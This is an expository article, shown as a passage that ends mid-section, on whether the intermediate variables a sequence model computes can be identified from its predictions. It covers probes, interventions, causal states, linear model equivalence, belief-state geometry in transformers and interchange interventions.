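# Same predictions, different intermediates: when can we say which variable a sequence model encodes?

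## How one prediction can come from different stored quantities

A sequence model is a computer program that predicts the next item in a sequence from the earlier items. The best-known sequence models are the language models behind chat assistants, which predict pieces of text. Researchers also train small ones on series of numbers, because they then know exactly which rule produced the data. Before making its prediction, a sequence model usually computes some other quantity from the input, such as a ratio or an estimate of which rule applies. Such a quantity is called an *intermediate*. Researchers want to know which intermediates a given model computes, but good predictions alone do not show which ones it uses.

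*How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) gives a simple example. A series of pairs obeys y = wx, where w is fixed within the series but not given to the model. The model receives x₁, y₁ and x₂ and has to predict y₂. If x₁ = 2, y₁ = 6 and x₂ = 5, the answer is 15, and one can reach it by storing different quantities. Most people would divide 6 by 2 to get w = 3, then multiply that by 5. One could also store 1/w, which is 1/3, and divide 5 by it. Or one could skip w, find that x₂ is 2.5 times x₁, and multiply 6 by 2.5. One could also multiply 5 by 6, store 30, and divide it by 2.

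| Stored quantity | Value here | Last step | Breaks down when |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = y₁/x₁ | 3 | 3 × 5 = 15 | x₁ = 0 |
| 1/w = x₁/y₁ | 1/3 | 5 ÷ 1/3 = 15 | x₁ = 0 or y₁ = 0 |
| x₂/x₁ | 2.5 | 2.5 × 6 = 15 | x₁ = 0 |
| x₂y₁ | 30 | 30 ÷ 2 = 15 | x₁ = 0 |

Kantamneni and colleagues mention the routes through w and through x₂/x₁, and conclude that a model may predict y₂ correctly without encoding w at all. They write a computation as Y = g(X, I), where X is the input, Y the output, I the intermediate and g the method that combines X and I. Because Y depends on both g and I, a change in one can cancel a change in the other and leave Y unchanged.

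### Three kinds of difference

Some of the routes in the table differ only in format. Storing w and storing 1/w differ in this way, because anyone who has one of these numbers can compute the other. Such a one-to-one re-expression of the same quantity is a *recoding*. Logarithms are another recoding, at least for positive numbers. A network could add log 3 to log 5, get log 15, and convert back at the end. Kantamneni and colleagues raise this possibility, along with the formula √(w²x²). But w² is a recoding of w only where the sign of w cannot vary, because 3 and −3 have the same square. With w = −3 and x₂ = 5, the formula gives 15, and the right answer is −15. In their data w runs from −0.75 to 0.75, so a network that held only w² would have to get the sign from somewhere else. That range also includes zero, where 1/w does not exist, and 1/w is very large near zero (for w = 0.001 it is 1,000).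 This is a reason to think a network is unlikely to store 1/w on those data, but it could still use 1/w everywhere except in a narrow band around zero.

The values w and x₂/x₁ are *different quantities computed from the same inputs*. If x₂ changes from 5 to 7, w stays at 3 while x₂/x₁ rises to 3.5. If y₁ changes from 6 to 8 instead, w rises to 4 while x₂/x₁ stays at 2.5. So neither quantity determines the other. Because w is a property of the whole series, it can be used for every later prediction, whereas x₂/x₁ compares two particular inputs and is of no use when x₃ arrives if x₂ is no longer available. Even so, the routes through w, x₂/x₁ and x₂y₁ all compute the same function of the three inputs, y₁x₂/x₁.

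No input-output test can therefore distinguish between recodings, or between different quantities computed from the same inputs, wherever all the divisions are defined. Even trying every possible triple of numbers would reveal no disagreement. Division by zero does not help much either, because the routes through w, x₂/x₁ and x₂y₁ all fail at x₁ = 0 and nowhere else.

*Rules that use different inputs* can give different predictions when a sequence breaks the rule behind the training data. Suppose the model has now also received y₂ = 15 and must predict y₃ for x₃ = 4. One rule takes w from the earliest pair (6/2 = 3) and another takes it from the latest pair (15/5 = 3), so both predict y₃ = 12. The two rules agree on every *valid sequence*, meaning every sequence that obeys the rule behind the training data. But if the tester supplies y₂ = 20 instead, the earliest pair still gives 12 and the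 latest pair gives 16. Testing networks on sequences that break the rule uses this difference to tell such rules apart. The same thing happens with recurrences, which are sequences in which each item is a fixed combination of earlier ones. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that adding the last three items gives the same result as doubling the last item and subtracting the one four places before the new one, so 1, 1, 2, 4, 7 continues with 13 on either rule.

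The number of such rules that agree depends on the data. Kantamneni and colleagues use data without noise, so every pair in a series gives exactly the same w, and a network may use any of them. With some measurement error in the y values, the pairs would disagree slightly, and ordinary test data would begin to distinguish the rules. But noise would not help distinguish w from x₂/x₁.

Two hypotheses about a network can also differ in more than one of these ways at once. If the network answers 16 after the false y₂ = 20, the tester learns that it relies on the latest pair, but not whether it stored 4, 1/4, the ratio x₃/x₂ = 0.8, or the product x₃y₂ = 80, since all of these lead to 16.

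### Looking inside a transformer

Since outputs leave these questions open, researchers look at what the network computes before it makes a prediction. Most of these networks are *transformers*, the standard design for language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes a transformer as a stack of layers that all read from and write to a shared store. Each item of the sequence enters as a list of numbers. Each layer then adds something to every list, using two components. Attention brings in information from other positions in the sequence, and a small network transforms the list at each position separately. The list at one layer and one position is a *hidden state*. The prediction comes from the hidden state at the last layer.

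In next-item prediction, each position can use only itself and earlier positions, which slightly narrows the quantities it could hold. A network can compute w once y₁ has arrived, but it cannot compute x₂/x₁ or x₂y₁ until x₂ arrives. The numbers in a hidden state are not labeled. If a hidden state contains w, it may be spread across many of those numbers, and the same hidden state may also contain x₂/x₁.

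One of the two main tools is a *probe*, a simple function, often a weighted sum, that a researcher fits to estimate a chosen quantity from hidden states. To probe for w, the researcher collects hidden states from many series, fits the weights so that the sum is as close to w as possible, and checks the fit on new series. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in w that the probe accounts for, where 1 is a perfect reading.

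An *intervention* changes a hidden state during a run to see how the prediction changes. This can reveal which intermediate a network stores when the outputs alone cannot. In our example, suppose the network stores its intermediate in one known place and we overwrite that number with 4. If the number stood for w, the prediction becomes 4 × 5 = 20. If it stood for x₂/x₁, the prediction becomes 4 × 6 = 24, and if it stood for x₂y₁, it becomes 4 ÷ 2 = 2. In a real network, we would first have to find where the intermediate is stored, which brings its own problems.

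Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that a successful probe shows that a quantity can be decoded from a layer, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, a successful intervention shows that changing the hidden state at that point changes the output under the test conditions, but not that the researcher has found the mechanism behind the behaviour. This limits what a probe can show about intermediates, because Kantamneni and colleagues count something as an intermediate only if the transformer uses it during the computation. A network could store w in a form that a probe can decode, as a by-product, and still compute y₂ using x₂/x₁.

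### Identifiability

Statisticians call the general problem a lack of identifiability. A statistical model has parameters, unknown numbers that govern what data it produces, and it is *identifiable* if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data. Enough observations will then, in principle, determine the values. Suppose instead that the data depend on two parameters, a and b, only through their sum. A million observations may show very precisely that the sum is 7, but a = 3 and b = 4 will fit them exactly as well as a = 1 and b = 6, and more data of the same sort cannot help.

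In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues apply the idea to explanations of neural networks, asking whether only one explanation meets a fixed set of standards for validity. They call two explanations incompatible if both have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this definition, w and x₂/x₁ belong to incompatible explanations. Whether w and 1/w do is partly the researcher's choice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in this kind of research, allows an explanation to count as unique up to symmetries that the researcher accepts in advance. Someone who only wants to know what information the network holds can reasonably include recodings, such as 1/w for w, among those symmetries.

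Whether an intermediate is identifiable also depends on the kind of evidence available. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. You can't tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but you can with a magnet. It is therefore best to call an intermediate *non-identifiable* relative to a given kind of evidence when at least two different answers fit all of that evidence.

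*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a very small network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If only one unit is switched off, every output is still correct. The explanations "A alone", "B alone" and "both" therefore all pass a test that checks only whether the named units reproduce the outputs. Preferring smaller explanations rules out "both", which is the true answer, and doesn't separate the other two because A and B are interchangeable. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the network output 1, but "B alone" predicts 0 and so fails. Setting B to 1 while X is 0 rules out "A alone" in the same way, leaving only "both". As long as some explanation fits perfectly, adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit. The example is easy because its designers knew which interventions to try, and in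 a large network that knowledge is usually missing.

### Why the question matters

To say that a model encodes w is to make a claim about its internals, and the evidence for such claims, most plainly accurate prediction, often fits a rival claim just as well. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical input-output behaviour may rely on very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut, and that the difference may appear only when a model fails in use. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that predicted planetary orbits very accurately. After they trained it further to output the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, which differed between slices of the data.

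Probes can mislead in a similar way. One can predict an orbit by computing the force from the planet's last two positions, as Newton would, or by fitting an ellipse to all its earlier positions and continuing the curve, as Kepler would. The two rules use different inputs but agree on valid orbits. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simulated orbits and varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, probes read the measurements of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but they also read the force at about 0.9. A researcher who had probed only for force might well have reported that the network computes forces. The force score was probably high because gravitational force depends only on the planet's position, which the network receives as input. With only two positions, the scores reversed, to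 about 0.999 for force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The evidence therefore comes from comparing the two scores, and even that compares only what probes can read out. Kantamneni and colleagues had the same problem with an oscillating spring. They could read the intermediates of three rival methods, although they suspected that the network used only one.

The same doubt extends to large language models. Earlier researchers had decoded the coordinates of cities and other places from the hidden states of Llama-2, a language model, and took this as evidence that it had the ingredients of a world model. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with fixed word vectors, which record only which words occur near each other in a body of text and involve no computation on the input. These vectors predicted the coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Llama-2 did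 considerably better, so word co-occurrence does not explain the whole result, but it can produce a good part of the apparent evidence for an internal map.

Researchers seldom explain why their evidence should favour one mechanism over its rivals. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten papers on the internal mechanisms of networks and found none with a section on the assumptions that would make its causal claims identifiable. Five of the ten relied on a score for how well the explanation fitted in place of such assumptions, and three more did so in part. Lin and Liu object that "Validation is not identification". They chose the papers by hand and a single coder judged them, so the counts are weak evidence of how common the practice is. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such section, but its coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have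 missed an assumption stated only in the body of a paper.

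## What the statistics of a sequence fix about a predictor's memory

Good predictions settle only some questions about what a predictor stores. The oldest results concern machines that read a sequence one item at a time and can access past items only through their memory. For these machines, we can prove which differences between histories the memory must preserve.

### Which histories a predictor has to separate

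John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the basic theorem in the 1950s, for machines that accept or reject strings of symbols. Two beginnings of a string are equivalent in their sense if, whatever continuation is added to both, the machine should accept both resulting strings or neither. Suppose a machine should accept strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of a's. The beginnings "ab" and "baaa" are equivalent because both contain an odd number of a's, and the machine needs to store only that the count so far is odd. A machine that is in the same state after two beginnings that are not equivalent will give the wrong answer on some continuation. The smallest correct machine has exactly one state for each group of equivalent beginnings, so this example needs two states, one for odd counts and one for even.

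For a predictor, probabilities replace acceptance. Two histories belong to the same *causal state* if every possible future, however long, has the same probability after both. Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield set out the theory in 2001, and *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) applies one of its corollaries to neural networks. A recurrent network's only record of the past is a fixed-size list of numbers that it carries from each position to the next. By the corollary, the network can predict as well as possible only if that list contains everything about the past that matters for the whole future.

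Two histories can give the same probabilities for the next item but different ones for the item after that, so a predictor can't safely merge histories just because they agree on the next item. Shai and colleagues use a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Suppose a predictor joins at an unknown point and sees 01. The random bit must come next, so the chance of a 0 is one half. If it sees 10 instead, the last item was equally likely to be the random bit, which is followed by a 0, or the fixed 0, which is followed by a 1. The chance of a 0 is again one half. But if a 0 arrives, the item after it must be a 0 for the history 01 and a 1 for the history 10, so a predictor that had merged the two histories would have to guess.

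In the series of pairs with y = wx, if the x values are independent of w, the pairs (2, 6) and (1, 3) support the same predictions about later pairs, while (2, 8) supports different ones. A recurrent network must therefore carry forward, from one pair to the next, information that determines w, and the ratio x₂/x₁ alone would not be enough.

However, the theorem fixes only which histories are grouped together, not the numbers that label the groups, so w, 1/w or any other recoding will work. A predictor may also store more than the minimum. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) describes a hidden state with two blocks. One block determines the probabilities of the next item. The other drifts at random, and the final readout does not use it. The predictions are optimal but contain no information about the second block.

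Transformers are another exception to the argument, because they can use every earlier position each time they make a prediction. A transformer may therefore keep no running summary and instead recompute what it needs from the whole history. Shai and colleagues concede that the implication for such networks is "much less obvious". They hypothesize, but do not prove, that the information about the whole future must be present at each position, somewhere across the layers.

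### Two coins

A small example shows how many labels can describe a predictor's memory. Someone picks one of two coins and tosses that same coin repeatedly. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.75 and coin B with probability 0.25, and the prior probability of A is 0.8. The odds in favour of A start at 0.8/0.2 = 4. A head is three times as likely from A as from B, so each head multiplies the odds by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After one head the odds are 12, and the probability that the next toss is a head is (12 × 0.75 + 0.25)/13 = 0.712.

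Another predictor could store the reciprocal odds, which start at 1/4 and fall to 1/12 after a head. It would need a different last step, (0.75 + 0.25 × 1/12)/(1 + 1/12), which also gives 0.712.

| Stored quantity | At the start | After a head | After a tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds for A | 4 | 12 | 4/3 |
| Reciprocal odds | 1/4 | 1/12 | 3/4 |
| Logarithm of the odds | 1.386 | 2.485 | 0.288 |
| Heads minus tails | 0 | 1 | −1 |
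| Probability that the next toss is a head | 0.65 | 0.712 | 0.536 |

The odds always equal 4 × 3ᵈ, where d is the number of heads minus the number of tails. One head gives d = 1, and so do two heads and a tail, so these histories share a causal state. By the theorem, a predictor must distinguish histories with different values of d but can forget everything else. Every row of the table meets that requirement. In this example, even the prediction itself could serve as the memory, because each value of d gives a different prediction. A predictor that kept separate counts of heads and tails would predict equally well but store more than it needs, and a transformer could recount the whole history at every toss. All these predictors make the same predictions on every possible sequence.

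### Linear models and changes of basis

We can prove more if we restrict how the memory works, usually by requiring updates and readout to be linear. This means they only multiply the stored numbers by constants and add the results.

The standard source for such models is a *hidden Markov model*. It has a set of unobserved states, moves between them at random, and emits an item at each move. (These are states of the source and have nothing to do with the hidden states of a network.) A *generalized hidden Markov model* keeps the same arithmetic but no longer requires the internal numbers to be probabilities. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, define it by a row vector v, one square matrix M(x) for each item x, and a column vector e. The probability of the sequence abc is the product

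v · M(a) · M(b) · M(c) · e.

The products must never be negative, v · e must equal 1, and the sum of all the matrices must leave e unchanged, so that the probabilities add up. After the history ab, the internal vector is v · M(a) · M(b). Dividing it by the probability of ab gives what Riechers and colleagues call the predictive vector. For an ordinary hidden Markov model, this is the belief state, which lists the probability of each of the source's states given the history.

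The two coins fit this form, with v = (0.8, 0.2). The matrix for heads multiplies the first number by 0.75 and the second by 0.25, the matrix for tails multiplies them by 0.25 and 0.75, and e adds the two numbers. A head turns (0.8, 0.2) into (0.6, 0.05), whose sum, 0.65, is the probability of a head.

For any invertible matrix S, we can replace v by v·S, each M(x) by S⁻¹·M(x)·S, and e by S⁻¹·e without changing the probability of any sequence, because each S cancels with the S⁻¹ next to it in the product. This changes every internal vector and, in general, every matrix. For example, one choice of S replaces the two weights with their sum and their difference.

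| | Weights of A and B | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.8, 0.2) | (1, 0.6) |
| After one head | (0.6, 0.05) | (0.65, 0.55) |
| After two heads | (0.45, 0.0125) | (0.4625, 0.4375) |
| Probability of the sequence | add both numbers | take the first number |

In the new version, the sum becomes half the sum plus a quarter of the difference after a head, and half the sum minus a quarter of the difference after a tail. Because of the minus sign, the matrix no longer holds probabilities of moving between states, but the model is still a valid generalized model.

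A change of basis is also the only way two minimal models of the same source can differ. A model with n numbers in its memory is minimal if its history vectors span all n dimensions and so do the column vectors used to read futures from them. Riechers and colleagues state this uniqueness without proof, but the proof is short. Let the rows of a matrix U be the linearly independent vectors of n histories, and let the columns of a matrix F be the linearly independent vectors of n futures. The product U·F is a table of sequence probabilities, so for the same histories and futures, a second minimal model must have matrices U′ and F′ with U′·F′ = U·F. All four matrices are invertible. Setting S = U⁻¹·U′ gives U′ = U·S, which translates the first model's vectors into the second's. Inserting one more item x between history and future then gives M′(x) = S⁻¹·M(x)·S.

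Uniqueness fails without minimality. If coin A were two identical coins with prior probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, a model could track three weights. Tosses can't distinguish the identical coins, so a model that started with 0.4 and 0.4 for them would give the same probabilities for every sequence.

This result excludes both the odds and the reciprocal odds as the memory of a minimal linear model. Multiplying the odds by 3 is a linear update, but the formula for the next toss divides one sum by another, which is not a linear readout. The smallest linear memory for the two coins has two numbers, such as the weights in the table. The exclusion applies only to predictors whose updates and readout must be linear. A transformer's layers are not linear, so one layer could store the odds and a later one could do the division. If researchers also allow any non-linear translation between stored numbers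 and variables, even more candidates fit.

Restrictions other than linearity can also narrow the choice. *A Neural-Network Framework to Learn History-Dependent Constitutive Laws* (Raj, Cao and colleagues, 2026) models how the stress in a metal depends on the history of its deformation. The network's memory is a set of internal variables. One learned function computes energy from the deformation and these variables, and another computes dissipation only from how fast the variables change. Raj and colleagues prove that if two such models give the same stress for every history, and a smooth one-to-one map relates their variables, then the map must be linear. The proof assumes that the variables and their rates of change can take any combination of values in an open region. Roughly, a nonlinear map would make dissipation depend on the variables' current values as well, which the model's form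 does not allow. Two networks trained from different starting weights did agree up to a linear map, with a median error of about 3%. The result depends on a form taken from physics, which a general sequence model does not have.

### Which prediction tasks reveal the source

A related question is whether a perfect predictor determines the hidden Markov model behind the data. *Masked prediction tasks* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) studies this for predictors that fill in missing items, and shows that the answer depends on what the predictor has to fill in. In the paper's models, a matrix O holds each state's probabilities of emitting each item, and a matrix T holds the probabilities of moving between states. The paper assumes that there are no more states than items, that neither matrix is degenerate, and that the source visits all states equally often in the long run.

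Predicting the second item from the first is not enough to determine O and T. In one counterexample, the best predictor depends only on the product O·T·Oᵀ, where Oᵀ is O with rows and columns swapped. The source has three states, and R is a rotation about the line on which all three coordinates are equal. Replacing O with O·R and T with Rᵀ·T·R is again a change of basis, and it leaves the product unchanged because R and Rᵀ cancel. If the rotation is small, all entries stay between 0 and 1, so the new matrices describe another valid hidden Markov model. The same rotation also leaves the best predictor unchanged for predicting the third item from the first, and for both tasks in reverse. A predictor can therefore do all four tasks perfectly without its predictions determining O and T.

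Predicting two items jointly from a third removes the freedom. The joint predictions form a three-way table, and in 1977 Joseph Kruskal published a proof that such a table has only one decomposition into simple parts if the parts are sufficiently independent. A two-way table has many, just as 12 can be written as 3 times 4 or 2 times 6. Liu and colleagues prove that O and T are then unique apart from the names of the states. They also prove that one pair of items is enough for a variant in which each state emits continuous values with a bell-shaped distribution, if the centres of the distributions also all have the same known length.

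These results concern the source and assume a predictor built correctly from O and T. A network could make the same predictions using a lookup table that contains neither matrix.

### What accurate predictions fix in the last layer

The readout of a standard language model has a restricted form, which makes a theorem about the model's last hidden state possible. The model computes a last hidden state f(x) from the text x and has a fixed vector g(y) for each item y. It gives y a probability proportional to the exponential of f(x)·g(y), the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of y and a reference item y₀ is therefore f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)), which is a linear function of the hidden state.

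Suppose that two models with d numbers in their last hidden states assign the same probabilities after every text. All these products are then equal too. If d of the differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, we can solve the d equations for f(x), which equals a fixed matrix times the other model's hidden state. Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues proved this in 2021 under a *diversity condition*, which requires that the differences, and also the hidden states, span all d dimensions. Conversely, as Hong notes, we can apply any invertible matrix to the hidden state without changing the predictions if we adjust the readout to match.

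For the two coins, if the last hidden state is a single number, that number must be a multiple of the logarithm of the odds that the *next toss* is a head. This logarithm is 0.619 at the start and 0.903 after one head. Neither the odds for coin A nor their reciprocal is a multiple of it, so the theorem excludes both from the last layer. The theorem does not constrain earlier layers, where the model could have used either one to compute 0.903.

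*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and lets the two models have hidden states of different sizes. Equal predictions then imply a linear match only within the part of each hidden state that affects the readout, and the components outside that part can differ in any way. Within it, certain linear properties hold either for all models with the same predictions or for none. One such property is that a weighted sum of the last hidden state shows how the model would answer if asked whether a text is in English. The limitation matters most for small experiments, because the diversity condition needs at least d + 1 different items. A language model with tens of thousands of items can satisfy it, but a network with 64 numbers in its last hidden state and a vocabulary of four items cannot, and its predictions constrain at most three of the 64 dimensions.

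The theorem also requires the predictions to be exactly equal. Marconato and colleagues note that real models may lack the capacity to match the data exactly, and that a model of the exponential form never gives any text a probability of zero. Small differences in prediction don't guarantee small differences inside the models. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) report in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* that Beatrix Nielsen and colleagues had shown that two sets of predictions can be close by the usual measure of distance even when the last hidden states differ.

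Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers. If two networks have the same outputs, and their later layers stretch or shrink small distances by at most a factor of 1 + L, then the networks agree at the earlier layer up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²). The agreement is exact when L is 0, but the bound is already 0.46 times the constant when L is 0.1. The condition cannot hold for both networks if one encodes the odds and the other encodes their reciprocals. As heads accumulate, the odds go from 4 to 12 to 36, so the steps between them triple while the steps between the reciprocals shrink to a third. Later layers that turn both series into the same outputs cannot both come close to preserving distances. The theorem does not rule out networks that violate the condition. Nelson and colleagues say that the condition is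 hard to check in practice, although some common training methods push networks towards it.

### Belief states in trained networks

The theorems thus allow many different representations in the inner layers, so finding out what networks actually store there takes experiments. Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and colleagues have studied this with sources whose belief states they can calculate exactly. They use the term *belief geometry* for the arrangement of all the belief states, or predictive vectors, that histories can produce.

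Riechers and colleagues trained networks on three main sources, which require increasingly unusual kinds of memory. Mess3 is an ordinary hidden Markov model with three states that emits three items. Successive updates scatter its belief states in a fractal pattern within a triangle. The Bloch Walk emits four items. No finite hidden Markov model can generate it, but a device with one qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, can, and its belief states lie in a disk. The Moon process emits three items. Neither a finite hidden Markov model nor a finite quantum device can generate it, but a generalized model whose state is three numbers can. The word "quantum" describes only the smallest model of the source, since in all three cases the data are ordinary sequences and the networks run on ordinary computers.

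They trained transformers and three types of recurrent network, each with four layers of 64 numbers, to predict the next item in sequences of eight. Then they joined the hidden states of all layers at one position into a list and fitted an affine map, a weighted sum plus a constant for each coordinate, from this list to the correct belief state. They did the same for untrained networks. They also used a rival target, the belief states of a classical approximation that remembers only the last three items. For the Bloch Walk, this approximation has 64 states, so it would fit exactly into one layer.

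The fits to the true belief states were close for every type of trained network and poor for untrained ones. To test the geometry, Riechers and colleagues compared the angle between the true belief states with the angle between the fitted ones for every pair of histories. For transformers and for LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, the two angles agreed with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00 on all three sources. For the classical approximation, the R² was 0.5 to 0.88 on Mess3, 0.42 to 0.56 on the Bloch Walk and 0.36 on the Moon process. On the Bloch Walk, the error of the fit to the true belief states fell by more than 80% in the first 20 to 40 rounds of training and kept falling as the predictions improved.

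This is good evidence against a memory that only lists the last three items. It is weaker evidence that the networks store beliefs about the whole future, because on these sources the next-item probabilities already determine the belief state. With the matrices that Riechers and colleagues publish for the Bloch Walk, one coordinate of the disk is proportional to the probability of item 0 minus that of item 1, and the other to the probability of item 2 minus that of item 3. On Mess3 and the Moon process, a linear map also recovers the belief state from the three next-item probabilities. A network that stored only the next-item probabilities would therefore pass the test on all three sources.

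The last hidden state of an accurate predictor has to supply the logarithms of the probability ratios. For the Bloch Walk, the relevant logarithms stay within 3% of a fixed multiple of the disk's coordinates, so most of the disk would appear in any network of this design that predicts well. A fourth source, in an appendix, does separate beliefs from next-item probabilities, because it has only two items and needs a memory of four numbers. The fits were close there as well, but one of the two items always resets the belief state to the same vector, so sequences of up to eight items produce at most sixteen different belief states.

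The earlier experiments by Shai and colleagues include a better test. They trained a transformer on a source that emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. Many of this source's 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next item, so they would coincide inside the transformer if it held only those probabilities. Distances between belief states, as read from the network, matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, while distances between next-item probabilities matched them with an R² of only 0.31. The fit succeeded only when the researchers joined all the layers, as no single layer contained the whole arrangement.

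Even a fit this close leaves several questions open. An affine map can absorb any change of basis, so the fit cannot show whether a network stores the weights of two coins or their sum and difference. It is evidence against a network storing only the odds, since belief states are not an affine function of odds. But a layer with 64 numbers can hold the probabilities, the odds and the log odds together, and the fit, like any probe, does not show which of them the network uses. Training tends to find a linear arrangement, but good prediction does not require one. Rick Goldstein chose the weights of a transformer by hand so that it solves the three-bit task perfectly, and Shai and colleagues report that its belief states are not linearly readable. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as moving information within the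 triangle of beliefs. It also credits Shai and colleagues with showing that transformers *must* represent the whole future, which is a stronger claim than their own paper makes.

Later work has found that one belief can have more than one natural code. Suppose a source has two independent parts, and the belief is (0.8, 0.2) about one part and (0.6, 0.4) about the other. A network could store the two pairs separately or store their product, the joint belief (0.48, 0.32, 0.12, 0.08). *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) proves that, for two agents that respond to each other, a joint belief that starts as such a product remains one after every update, so storing only the factors loses no information. Transformers trained on such data developed separate linear representations of the two beliefs. An affine fit can partly distinguish the codes, because an affine map can recover the factors from the joint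 belief by adding entries but cannot do the multiplication needed to recover the joint belief from the factors. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) also concerns codes of this kind.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six publicly available language models. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models that it had not been trained on, and fitted linear probes to its hidden states near the end of each sequence. At the best layer, the probes had an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and the hidden Markov model. The predictions alone would not have suggested this, because in the language model the paper describes in most detail, they were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five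 letters.

Balcells and colleagues consider whether next-item probabilities, rather than the belief state, could explain their results. They note that no linear probe can distinguish the two on Mess3. On two of their other families of sources, the hidden states predicted the belief state better than the true next-item probabilities or their logarithms did. On a further family, the comparison with the probabilities was mixed. When they shifted the hidden states towards the values for a different belief, the models' predictions moved to match it, which did not happen when they inserted a random belief. But next-item probabilities are part of the belief state, so changing them could have produced the whole effect. To check, they moved the belief in a direction that leaves the next-item probabilities unchanged, and probes could still read the change in later layers. Whether the change affects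 predictions further ahead is unresolved.

Nobody can calculate the correct belief states for ordinary text, so researchers have to search for the shape without knowing the target. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents in large language models. Several components of a hidden state can also span such a shape without representing a mixture of beliefs, if each responds to a different range of the same variable. Only one of the candidate clusters was supported by evidence from both prediction and intervention.

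## What matching a network to an algorithm can and cannot prove

A more demanding test than a probe starts with a complete algorithm for how the network might reach its answer. The researcher assigns each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network, then checks whether changing that part has the effect the algorithm predicts. If it always does, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, a simpler description that remains correct under intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) sets out the general theory and treats many other methods for studying the inside of networks as special cases.

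### Swapping a variable between two inputs

For pairs that obey y = wx, one possible algorithm computes w = y₁/x₁ and then y₂ = w·x₂. It gives 15 for the *base* input (x₁ = 2, y₁ = 6, x₂ = 5) and 8 for the *source* input (x₁ = 4, y₁ = 4, x₂ = 8). If we run it on the base input again but replace w with its source value, 1, before the last step, the answer becomes 5, because x₂ is still 5.

The matching operation on the network is an *interchange intervention*. The researcher runs the network on both inputs, copies the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds w from the source run into the base run, and then runs the remaining layers. If the network then outputs 5, it has behaved as the algorithm predicts.

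An algorithm that stores x₂/x₁ predicts a different output, 12, because its stored value for the source is 2 and its last step multiplies that value by the base's y₁.

| Stored quantity | Base value | Source value | Source value swapped into base | Base value swapped into source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 3 | 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| 1/w | 1/3 | 1 | 5 ÷ 1 = 5 | 8 ÷ 1/3 = 24 |
| x₂/x₁ | 2.5 | 2 | 2 × 6 = 12 | 2.5 × 4 = 10 |
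| x₂y₁ | 30 | 32 | 32 ÷ 2 = 16 | 30 ÷ 4 = 7.5 |

The four algorithms give the same answer without a swap, but w, x₂/x₁ and x₂y₁ lead to three different answers after a swap. A swap can also show that a variable a probe would read is only a by-product. If the later layers use only w, swapping x₂/x₁ leaves the answer at 15, which refutes the proposal that the network uses x₂/x₁.

A single pair of inputs can be unlucky. With x₁ = 1, y₁ = 6 and x₂ = 5 as the source, w is 6 and x₂/x₁ is 5, and both swaps into the base give 30. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. (If the answers are numbers, somebody also has to decide how close is close enough.)

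### Learning where a variable is

To make a swap, we need to know which part of the hidden state to copy, which is difficult when w is spread over several of the stored numbers. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the sum and the difference of w and x₂/x₁, and later layers recover w by averaging them. The base gives (5.5, 0.5) and the source gives (3, −1). Copying only the first number produces (3, 0.5), which corresponds to w = 1.75, a value that belongs to neither input. But if we first rotate the hidden states by 45 degrees, one coordinate becomes a multiple of w and the other a multiple of x₂/x₁. Copying only the coordinate for w and rotating back gives (3.5, −1.5), whose average is 1, and the network outputs 5.

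The rotation here is the *alignment map*, the function that shows which part of a hidden state stands for which variable. It must be reversible because the network can continue only from an ordinary hidden state.

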